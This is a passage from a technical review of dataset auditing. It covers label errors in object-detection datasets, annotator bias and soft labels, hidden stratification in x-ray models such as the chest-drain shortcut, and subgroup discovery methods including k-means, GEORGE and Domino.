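2. Two annotators drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 people chose the class of the object in each box.
4. Experts removed duplicate boxes.

For the Cityscapes training images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added missing objects. The table shows the errors as a percentage of the original number of boxes. The last two columns count only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class received at least 80% of the votes:

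| Dataset | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class | Missing, large and clear | Badly placed, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

Missing boxes are the most common error overall, and wrong class labels are rare everywhere. But among large, clear objects, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four datasets. An unlabelled object that overlaps a labelled one can count as a badly placed box, so the two types of error are not fully distinct. In KITTI, about 16,000 of the 22,710 missing boxes were in areas that the original annotators had marked "don't care", and many people would not call those errors.

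The study then tested error-finding methods against these differences, mostly using boxes from Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any object named in words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every disagreement | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Rank disagreements by the detector's confidence | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
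| ObjectLab | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| MetaDetect | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Loss inspection | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Simply ranking by confidence did best. On COCO its precision was 38% and its recall 51%. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off to maximise F1 using the correct answers, which a real audit team would not have. (Loss inspection used a different detector, but ranking by confidence also beat it when both used that one.)

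Reviewing every disagreement found at least 98% of the errors, but on COCO reviewers would have had to check about 48 boxes per error found. With an older detector, the same approach could find only 57% of COCO's errors. This suggests that better detectors have largely removed the limit seen in the pedestrian study, and that the harder problem now is choosing which boxes to review. The 98% may be slightly too high, because a box counted as finding an error even if the two overlapped only slightly.

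The best method also depends on what counts as an error. When only large, clear errors counted, MetaDetect came first on three of the four datasets. Most scores fell, partly because a correctly flagged small object now counted as a false alarm.

### Why missing labels are harder to find

A reviewer can find a wrong class or a badly placed box by checking the existing boxes one at a time, but finding a missing box requires searching the whole image. Similarly, a program can score an existing label by comparing it with a detector's prediction, but it has nothing to score for an unlabelled object unless the detector finds it.

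Detectors learn consistent omissions in their training labels, just as other models learn systematic errors. If annotators often left out distant pedestrians, a detector trained on their labels treats such pedestrians as background, so its predictions match the labels even where those pedestrians are unlabeled.

The results on KITTI fit this explanation. RT-DETR, a model trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 78.5 on those labels but 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on the original labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth of six models to first. KITTI was an important exception, since model rankings stayed largely the same in the study as a whole. A team looking for missing labels should therefore include a detector trained on other data.

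### Artificial errors and real ones

Re-annotation is expensive, so researchers often damage good labels on purpose and measure how many of the planted errors a method finds. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, used planted errors for training as well. They deleted objects, changed their classes or added imaginary ones, and trained a network to spot the changes. On Cityscapes, they then tested it on both planted and real errors:

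| | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to find | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 | 323 |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Precision | 40% | 7% |
| Recall | 96% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Much of this gap arises because there were far fewer real errors to find, while the number of false alarms barely changed. If there had been 3,106 real errors and the network had found 70% of them with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been 32% and its F1 score 0.44. A test with planted errors should therefore use a realistic error rate, or it will make reviewing look much more productive than it is.

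The fall in recall suggests that the real errors were also harder to find. The planted errors in Cityscapes affected only objects of at least 800 pixels, and deletions, class changes and imaginary objects were equally likely. In contrast, the re-annotated collections had few wrong classes and many small objects missing from the labels.

Even 70% is not the network's true recall, because the researchers built the list of 459 real errors by reviewing items flagged by this network or one older method. The list leaves out any error that both missed. Some of the 4,568 items counted as false alarms might also be real errors that nobody had confirmed.

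### What re-annotation misses

Re-annotation has errors of its own. In the 2026 study, experts searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects that the old or new labels had missed:

| Dataset | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels | Missed after restoring valid original boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
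| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 7.2% |

The last column reflects a check of original boxes that had no match in the new labels. COCO had 3,057 such boxes, and reviewers judged two thirds of them valid. Treating the new labels as perfect would have wrongly counted about 2,000 correct boxes as errors. The rates are probably minimums, because only one expert checked each image.

The COCO figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels contain about 10.3. The experts may have been less strict about crowds or tiny objects. That would explain why they found only 13.1% of objects missing from the original labels, even though the re-annotators added thousands of boxes to those labels.

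Quick relabelling can make labels worse. In the pedestrian study, asking 11 people only "is this a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. The full procedure took 125 seconds per box and, in a check of 200 images, had missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians.

### Bias towards the proposed class

When annotators chose a class in the 2026 study, they saw the class that an earlier annotator had proposed. To measure how much this swayed them, the researchers had 11 people label a sample of the same objects without any suggestion.

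For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received 90.2% of the votes when annotators saw it as a suggestion and 73.4% when they didn't, a difference of almost 17 percentage points. The difference was 7 points in Pascal VOC and 6 in Cityscapes. In KITTI, the proposed class received a slightly smaller share of the votes with the suggestion than without it. The suggestion probably had more influence on kitchen objects because many of them look alike, such as a cup and a bowl seen from above.

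Labelling without suggestions took about twice as long, so the researchers used it only on the sample and corrected the other votes mathematically. For kitchen objects, they multiplied the proposed class's share by 0.3 and rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. A proposed class with 90% of the votes drops to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.10), or 73%, while one with all the votes stays at 100%. The correction removed a little over half of the bias on average.

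In an audit, the same bias would lead reviewers to accept wrong labels in the unflagged sample, which would make recall look too high. Reviewers can avoid this by labelling that sample without seeing the existing labels. Mixing flagged and unflagged items also helps, because reviewers can't tell which labels the program flagged.

### Soft labels for ambiguous items

Suppose 7 of 11 annotators call an object a cup and 4 call it a bowl. The majority label is "cup", while the soft label is 64% cup and 36% bowl. If the original label was "bowl", an audit based on the majority vote would count it as an error. With the soft label, auditors can treat the object as ambiguous and count an error only when agreement among annotators is above a chosen level. On COCO, raising that level from 50% to 80% reduced the count of missing boxes from 16,219 to 11,855.

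Eleven votes give only a rough idea of how people in general would vote. The Wilson interval for seven out of 11 runs from 35% to 85%, so another 11 people might well have preferred "bowl". For 28 out of 44, the same proportion, it runs from 49% to 76%. Collecting 11 votes took about 20 seconds of work per object and collecting 44 took 100 seconds or more, so it makes sense to collect extra votes only for disputed objects.

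The soft labels in the 2026 study matched expert opinion fairly well. Objects that experts considered clear examples of a class averaged 74% to 84% of the votes for that class, and doubtful ones averaged 39% to 45%. Training on soft labels improved how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, but only slightly and inconsistently. The soft labels cover only an object's class, so they don't show whether annotators would agree on where its box should go.

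## Searching for hidden subgroups by hand, and the x-ray studies that compare it with clustering

Re-annotating data with the same label set can't reveal hidden subgroups. In their 2019 paper on hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to look for them: people can label the subgroups in advance, people can look for patterns in the model's errors, or a program can cluster the model's internal features. They tried all three on x-rays, and a longer 2020 version of the paper adds experiments on ordinary photographs.

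### Three ways to search

Labelling the subgroups in advance is called schema completion. Experts write a more detailed label set and apply it to the test data, so developers can calculate accuracy for each subgroup. Nobody has to relabel the much larger training set, and a professional body could agree on a standard list of subgroups for everyone to report. But the labelling takes a lot of expert time, since each x-ray may need labels for the type of fracture, its position, the patient's age and any equipment in the picture. It also misses any subgroup that isn't on the list, and the list can go out of date when a new treatment or disease changes what the images look like.

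In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for kinds of case that are more common there than among its correct answers. This is less work than labelling every possible subgroup, and the expert doesn't need a list to start from. But the expert can only find patterns they recognise, and can easily overlook rare subgroups. In the earlier example with 10 hairline cracks among 1,000 fractures, the model would miss about 30 ordinary breaks and four cracks. Someone reading those 34 x-rays might not see the four cracks as a pattern.

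In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters the test images by the features the model computes for them, and an expert interprets any cluster with an unusually high error rate. This method takes the least time from experts because the program does the searching, but it can't find a subgroup that the model's features don't separate from the rest of the class.

### Labelling the subgroups in advance

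CIFAR-100 is convenient for testing the first approach because its photographs already have two levels of labels. Each of its 20 broad classes, such as marine mammals, contains five equally common narrower ones, such as dolphins. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the broad labels only, then used the narrow ones to check its accuracy. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst narrow class was more than 30 percentage points below the average.

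Some of this variation could be chance, so they also shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and measured accuracy on the random groups. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance accounts for perhaps a third of the original variance and real differences between the kinds of picture account for the rest.

They then damaged the training data for one narrow class at a time, either by removing 75% of its pictures or by giving 25% of them a wrong broad label:

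| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| 75% of the narrow class removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| 25% of its labels wrong | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Accuracy on mountains fell by 17 to 19 points, while accuracy on outdoor scenes as a whole fell by only five.

The hip x-rays came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and a radiologist labelled the fractures by position and severity. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures (a sensitivity of 0.981), but 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. It detected 99.6% of severely displaced fractures.

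Both low sensitivities were significantly below the overall sensitivity, but the subtle group contained only 38 fractures, so 0.900 means about four were missed. With four misses in 38, the Wilson interval for the detection rate is 76% to 96%. The paper gives the neck fractures, which made up 13% of the total, as an example of rarity lowering sensitivity. That explanation is doubtful because an even rarer type, fractures just below the hip joint, had a sensitivity of 0.957, though with only 29 cases this could be chance.

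For the other x-rays, the main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen abnormal x-ray higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Unlike sensitivity, the AUC doesn't depend on how high a score must be for the model to call an x-ray abnormal, so the two measures can give different results. In the hip x-rays, the differences in sensitivity between subgroups were statistically significant, but the differences in AUC were not.

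MURA is a collection of bone and joint x-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist had relabelled the 714 test cases by type of abnormality. The last column of the table gives sensitivity when the alarm threshold is so low that half of the normal x-rays also set it off:

| Type of abnormality | Share of abnormal cases | Share originally labelled "abnormal" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
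| Metalwork, such as an implant | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 80% |

The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metalwork and 0.76 for degenerative disease. An AUC of 0.76 means the model ranked an x-ray with degenerative disease below a normal one about a quarter of the time. Degenerative disease was the most common abnormality, so rarity can't explain the low AUC. Its signs are subtle, and 40% of the x-rays in which the radiologist saw it were labeled "normal".

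The original labels came from radiologists' everyday work, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter much. The search for a subgroup therefore uncovered a systematic label error. If the training labels had the same error, the model learned to classify many worn joints as normal. Metalwork had fewer examples and less accurate labels than fractures, but the model detected it better, probably because metal is far brighter than anything else on an x-ray.

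Checking subgroups one at a time can mislead when they overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied a model that classifies small regions of breast x-rays. Architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, made a missed abnormality more likely even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly linked to missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms. Separating overlapping causes this way requires labels for all of them on the same images, which adds to the already heavy labeling work of schema completion.

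### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known case came from an error audit of ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an x-ray.

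A radiologist looked through the errors of a model trained on this collection and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. To check the pattern, the radiologist labelled the test x-rays for drains. The table again gives sensitivity at a threshold that half of the x-rays without the condition would set off:

| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
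| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The model is most needed for patients without a drain, because their collapsed lung may be undiagnosed and can be fatal if untreated. When a patient has a drain, a doctor has already found and treated the collapse, so an alert adds almost nothing. The model had probably learned to look for the drain, which is much easier to see than a small collapse. A hospital that relied on the overall AUC of 0.87 would get a model that works better on patients who have already been treated than on those who may still need a diagnosis.

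The model's reports of a collapsed lung were also less reliable when the x-ray showed no drain. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 90% when there was a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected a gap because most x-rays of collapsed lungs showed a drain, drains are easy to see, and the x-rays that showed them had accurate labels.

It is less clear how common drains were. The paper reports them in 80% of the collapsed lungs. But if the three AUCs use the same x-rays for comparison, the overall AUC of 0.87 should be a weighted average of the other two, which implies that only about 59% had drains. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used drain labels for 3,543 randomly chosen cases from the same collection and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. Their experiments still support the main finding, because their models gave consistently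 higher pneumothorax scores to x-rays with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

Models don't have to fail in this way. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 chest x-ray examinations for collapsed lungs, drains, fractures and air under the skin. For ordinary collapsed lungs, the model's AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 when there was no drain. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright. Of the four subgroups tested, only this one was not among the 124 findings, which is weak evidence that detailed training labels help. But a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

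Only 65 of those collapsed lungs had no drain, and the test x-rays came from the same sources as the training data. The model's maker paid for the study and employed most of its authors. Even so, the study would probably have detected a drop as large as the one from 0.94 to 0.77.

### What k-means found

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether k-means, the clustering method described earlier, could have found these subgroups without the radiologist's labels. They applied it to one class at a time, such as all the test x-rays labelled "pneumothorax":

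1. For each image, take the list of numbers from which the model computes its final answer.
2. Run k-means four times, to get two, three, four and five clusters.
3. In each run, ignore clusters of 100 images or fewer and pick the two with the largest difference in error rate.
4. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.

If the method works, the cluster with many errors should contain far more of the difficult subgroup than the cluster with few:

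| Class | Subgroup | Share of whole class | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | with a chest drain | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | bears | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Outdoor scenes (CIFAR-100) | forests | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Household items (CIFAR-100) | lamps | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | metalwork | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | degenerative disease | 43% | 12% | 8% |

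Clustering worked very well on x-rays of collapsed lungs. Chest drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and only 17% of the high-error one, so an expert who looked at the high-error cluster would have seen mostly untreated patients. The separation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Bears were six times as common in the high-error cluster as in the low-error one, but almost two thirds of the high-error cluster was other animals.

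On MURA, clustering failed for both subgroups, with differences of only three and four percentage points. Both clusters also contained far less degenerative disease than the class as a whole, so unless the study counted the cases differently, most of the degenerative cases were in clusters that the procedure did not return.

The results probably differ because k-means can only separate images that the model represents differently. A model that relies on chest drains represents x-rays with and without them very differently. Degenerative disease is subtle, and many x-rays showing it were labelled normal, so training did little to make the model represent it separately. This doesn't explain the result for metalwork, which the model detected almost perfectly. Perhaps k-means grouped those images by something even more obvious, such as which joint they showed.

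Even in the good result, if k-means had split the collapsed lungs into just two clusters, the shares in the table imply that the high-error cluster would have held only about 6% of the class, including about a quarter of the patients without drains. Such a cluster can reveal that a subgroup exists, but its error rate would be a poor estimate of the model's error rate on the whole subgroup.

More importantly, the researchers already knew which subgroups to count. An expert who didn't would have had to notice that something was missing from a set of x-rays, which is harder than noticing a tube. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that such clusters would be useful in practice, and thought teams might have to keep relying on slow human review.

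Olesen and colleagues later used clustering to find a subgroup that nobody had labelled. They clustered x-rays by the features of a model that detects atelectasis (the loss of air from part of a lung). They noticed that heart monitor cables were more common in some clusters than others when they compared those where the model performed best and worst, so they labelled 100 x-rays from each. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the worst cluster and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. This pattern is consistent with the model treating cables as a sign of disease. The researchers were not radiologists, but cables are fairly easy to recognise, and checking 400 images took much less work than labelling the whole collection.

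### When the records contain only half of the problem

Many datasets record attributes of each item, such as the patient's sex or the angle of the x-ray. Comparing accuracy across these attributes is the check that takes the least work, because the labels already exist. But a recorded attribute may only be correlated with the real cause of a difference in accuracy. Models that detect collapsed lungs had performed differently on men and women, and researchers had looked for an anatomical explanation. When Olesen and colleagues tested a model on equal shares of men and women with chest drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Drains, which the datasets did not record, probably explain much of the gap.

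*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an analysis by recorded attributes can miss. The researchers added two artefacts to chest x-rays, a hospital tag in one corner and a set of bright vertical lines. In the strongest version, each artefact appeared in 80% of the x-rays with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, so a model trained on these images could use the artefacts as a shortcut. In the test images, the artefacts were equally common in both groups. The researchers then pretended that the records mentioned the lines but not the tags.

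A small example shows what happens to the analysis. Suppose the model's accuracy on four equally large groups is:

| | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| No lines | 90% | 70% |
| Lines | 80% | 40% |

Someone who knows only about the lines sees 80% accuracy without them and 60% with them, a gap of 20 points. The real gap between the best and worst groups is 50 points.

The experiment produced the same pattern. Analysis by the recorded artefact showed a gap but missed the much larger one caused by the two artefacts together. Bissoto and colleagues then used a simplified version of Domino, a subgroup discovery method that clusters images by an embedding and the model's predictions. The method had no information about either artefact, but several of its 15 groups matched the real combinations and had about the same accuracy as them. One group matched none of the combinations, perhaps because of something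 in the original x-rays.

These artefacts were large and strongly linked to the label, so they were easier to find than most real subgroups. The same study therefore also tested 22,281 unaltered chest x-rays. Automated discovery repeatedly found groups in which the model was less than 60% accurate at recognising enlarged hearts, compared with around 90% in most groups. Analysis by 20 recorded attributes found no group with accuracy that low.

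That comparison favours discovery because, for the recorded attributes, Bissoto and colleagues gave each x-ray the average accuracy of all the groups it belonged to. If an x-ray belongs to one group with 80% accuracy and 19 groups with 87%, its average is 86.7%, which almost completely hides the weak group. They averaged the discovered groups too, but only over repeated runs of the same method, which probably hides less.

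In 68,496 pictures of skin lesions, automated discovery found a group that the model classified with only 5% accuracy. The group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so the model must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant. The discovered groups matched recorded visual features such as colour and size quite well, but analysis by those features alone did not expose the failure.

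The discovered groups of chest x-rays did not match recorded sex, age or ethnicity well, so the records did little to explain them. Replacing the general-purpose embedding with one trained on medical images made no clear difference to the gaps. In the conference's published reviews, reviewers also noted that the Bissoto and colleagues paper had no significance tests, did not give the groups' sizes and offered little advice on what to do about the groups.

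### Fifteen discovered groups against seventeen recorded ones

The same team answered some of these criticisms in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using the same chest x-rays. This time they compared each discovered group with individual recorded groups, such as women or patients over 60:

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
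| Range of sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

Accuracy has a much wider range across the discovered groups than across the recorded groups, but almost entirely because of one discovered group, A5. Without A5, the lowest accuracy among the discovered groups is 0.76, and their range is 16 percentage points, compared with 14 for the recorded groups.

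A5 consists of x-rays that the model nearly always called "enlarged heart". The model's sensitivity in this group was 0.98, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it correctly called negative, was 0.02. About 61% of these patients had the condition, so calling nearly all of them positive gave an accuracy of 0.61. That is not unusual for this model, since its overall results imply that roughly 58% of its positive predictions were right. A5 therefore looks more like a collection of the model's positive predictions than a special kind of patient.

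This can happen because the discovery method uses those predictions to form its groups. A group of mostly positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity, and a group of mostly negative ones will have the reverse. The researchers correctly argue that differences in how common the disease was can't explain the wide range of sensitivity, but grouping by prediction could explain much of it. Groups based on recorded attributes such as age don't have this advantage, because they are formed without using the predictions.

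Some of the other groups are more informative. One contained mainly men with a high body-mass index, and the model detected only about 10% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. This gap did not appear in the recorded groups, where sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for the most obese patients. The 10% figure is a rough estimate, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way.

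Several groups had no clear explanation in the records. Two groups of patients with tubes or other support devices had similar records, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. In another group, where the model's accuracy was 0.76, the researchers looked at the images and noticed pacemakers. Existing pacemaker labels covered only 200 of the test x-rays, so an analysis by recorded attributes would probably have missed the pattern.

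Grouping patients by recorded attributes also revealed a difference for Black patients that automated discovery missed. The model's sensitivity for them was 0.60 and its specificity 0.89, compared with 0.47 and 0.94 overall, so it detected a larger share of their enlarged hearts but also raised false alarms more often. None of the 15 discovered groups was significantly associated with Black patients.

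## How automated subgroup discovery works and how often it succeeds

In the 2019 x-ray study, k-means separated collapsed lungs with chest drains from those without, but it failed on worn joints and metal implants. Most later methods follow the same recipe and try to improve its steps:

1. Embed the items, so that each photograph or x-ray becomes a list of numbers.
2. Group them, using both the similarity of their embeddings and the model's errors.
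3. Describe each group, in words or with typical examples.

K-means used the model's errors only after it had formed the clusters. Many newer methods use them while forming the groups. This helps because x-rays can resemble each other in ways unrelated to the model's mistakes, such as which wrist they show.

### What counts as finding a subgroup

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. A discovery method receives a trained model and a set of labelled items, and returns several groups of items. Each group has to meet two demands. The first is that the model does badly on it:

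accuracy inside the group < accuracy outside the group − ε

Here ε is a gap chosen in advance, such as 10 percentage points. The group must also be recognisable, meaning that its items share a feature an expert would have a name for, such as "collapsed lung without a chest drain".

It is easy to find a group that meets only one of the two demands, low accuracy and a recognisable shared feature. A group made up of all the model's mistakes has an accuracy of 0%, but its items may have nothing else in common. X-rays of left wrists are recognisable as a group, but the model may classify them as accurately as X-rays of right wrists.

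A program can't check the second demand by itself, so researchers usually test discovery methods on subgroups that people have already labelled. A method succeeds if one of its groups consists largely of the known subgroup:

P(item is in the known subgroup | item is in the returned group) > β

where β is another threshold chosen in advance. This is a condition on precision only. A group of ten hairline cracks would pass even if the dataset contained 100 of them. The usual measure, precision-at-10, is looser still. It takes the ten items that the method places most confidently in a group and counts how many belong to the known subgroup.

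### GEORGE: clustering within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe GEORGE, a method from 2020 that looks for subgroups and then tries to make the model better at them:

1. Train an ordinary model on the class labels.
2. For each item, take the features from which the model computes its answer, and compress them into a shorter list of numbers.
3. Cluster each class separately.
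4. Train a new model to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

If the training data has 900 ordinary breaks and 100 hairline cracks, standard training mostly improves a model's accuracy on the breaks. If the clusters matched the two kinds of fracture, the last step would raise the model's accuracy on the cracks until it was about as high as on the breaks.

Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a model's own features reflect the subgroups that matter. The model's answer depends only on those features, so it would be equally accurate on cracks and breaks if both had the same distribution of features. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, but the difference may be too small for a clustering program to detect. The cracks could lie along one edge of a single cloud of fractures, with no empty space between them and the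 breaks.

They tested GEORGE on four tasks. One was to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where 95% of the birds had the matching background. Another was to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 after the researchers had removed 95% of the 8s. The third was to recognise blond hair in portraits, where only 6% of the blond people were men, and the fourth was to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones. The table shows how well the best-matching cluster recovered each subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster that belonged to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that was in the cluster:

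| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |
| Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |

The clusters reached at least these figures in every run, except for the 8s (80% of runs) and the biopsies (70%).

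For the rare subgroups, recall was high but precision was mostly low. Among 1,000 blond people, 60 would be men, and a cluster with this recall and precision would contain about 53 of them along with 324 women. Someone looking through the cluster would see about six women for every man and might not guess what was wrong. The cluster is still useful for retraining because men are more than twice as common in it as in the whole class.

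Retraining raised accuracy on the worst subgroup in three of the tasks, at a small cost to overall accuracy:

| Task | Worst subgroup, ordinary training | Worst subgroup, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Blond hair | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

A second experiment on the birds produced a larger gain, from 60.7% to 83.3%. In that experiment, birds on unusual backgrounds had more weight in the data used to choose the final version of each model.

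On the skin lesions, GEORGE found a subgroup that the researchers had not been looking for. About half of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch next to them, which made them very easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the lesions without a patch further, and at least 77% of the lesions in one of the resulting clusters had needed a biopsy. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on lesions without a patch and 0.875 on those that needed a biopsy.

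Retraining hardly changed the last figure, even with the true subgroup labels. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that a model gets wrong because they are rare from those that are inherently hard, and only the first kind benefits from this sort of retraining. Lesions that doctors could not diagnose by eye probably belong to the second kind.

Even without retraining, low accuracy on the worst cluster can warn developers that a model performs poorly on a subgroup, though it tends to understate the problem. The ordinary blond-hair model was 95.7% accurate overall, 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster and 40.3% accurate on blond men. The women in the cluster probably account for much of the difference between the last two figures.

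### Domino: fitting groups to embeddings, labels and predictions

Eyuboglu and colleagues developed Domino, which uses a separate model for the embeddings. For photographs, this model is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a donkey lies near the words "a photo of a donkey". For x-rays, they trained similar models on images paired with radiologists' reports.

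Domino then fits a mixture model. This resembles k-means, except that an item can belong partly to several groups and each group also has its own typical labels and predictions. The program looks for the groups that maximise

Σ over items of log [ Σ over groups of P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ ]

The first two factors favor groups whose items look alike, and the other two favor groups whose items share a label and a prediction, such as fractures that the model classified as healthy.

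The weight γ keeps the embedding from outweighing the model's errors. Suppose the model called a fracture healthy, and that it called 90% of the fractures in group A healthy but only 10% of those in group B. The prediction then favours group A by 9 to 1. Domino shortens embeddings of more than about 256 numbers to 128. If each of the 128 numbers fits group B just 1.2 times better, the embedding favours B by 1.2¹²⁸, or about 14 billion to one, and the prediction makes no difference. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises the 9 to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so the two kinds of evidence have similar weight. They advise users to lower γ if the groups look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them.

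Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the labels and predictions differ most. For example, a group would rank near the top if every x-ray in it were labelled "fracture" but the model predicted a fracture in only 20% of them.

To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of hairline cracks might be "fracture". Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and picks the closest phrase. For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For x-rays, they came from doctors' reports. Domino can't correctly name a subgroup that none of the phrases describes.

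The simplified version in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* leaves out the labels so that a hospital can apply it to new patients whose diagnosis isn't known yet. Without labels, it can't tell a correct positive from a false alarm. This probably helps explain why one of its 15 groups was little more than a collection of positive predictions.

### A benchmark of 1,235 constructed settings

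Few datasets record the subgroups on which models fail, so Eyuboglu and colleagues made their own test cases. They took photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity that already had detailed labels, hid some of those labels and altered the data to make a model fail on a chosen subgroup. They kept a setting only if the trained model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on that subgroup:

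| Type of subgroup | How the researchers created it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | made the subgroup 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | linked the class to another attribute, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Mislabelled | gave 1–30% of the subgroup wrong labels | 327 |

In the correlated settings, the subgroup consists of the items that don't follow the correlation. For example, if most collapsed lungs have drains, the subgroup contains collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with drains.

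Domino found 36% of the 1,235 subgroups. The best earlier method found 23% or 24% (the paper implies both figures). In photographs, Domino's top-ranked name was right for 35% of the rare subgroups, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabelled ones. The right name was among the top ten in about half of the settings or slightly more. The paper's summary gives 35% as the overall naming rate, which matches the rate for rare subgroups, the lowest of the three.

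On correlated subgroups in photographs, a simple baseline that sorted images only by their label and the model's prediction beat Domino. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses have no drain, so the missed cases already form a fairly pure group. Correlated subgroups make up more than half of the benchmark. For such failures, an expert who reads through the missed cases may need no discovery method, as in the radiologist's original error audit. Domino was much more useful for rare and mislabelled subgroups in photographs, where its average precision-at-10 was 64%, about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE.

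Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, later compared four methods on the 886 settings that are public. The table gives the average precision-at-10:

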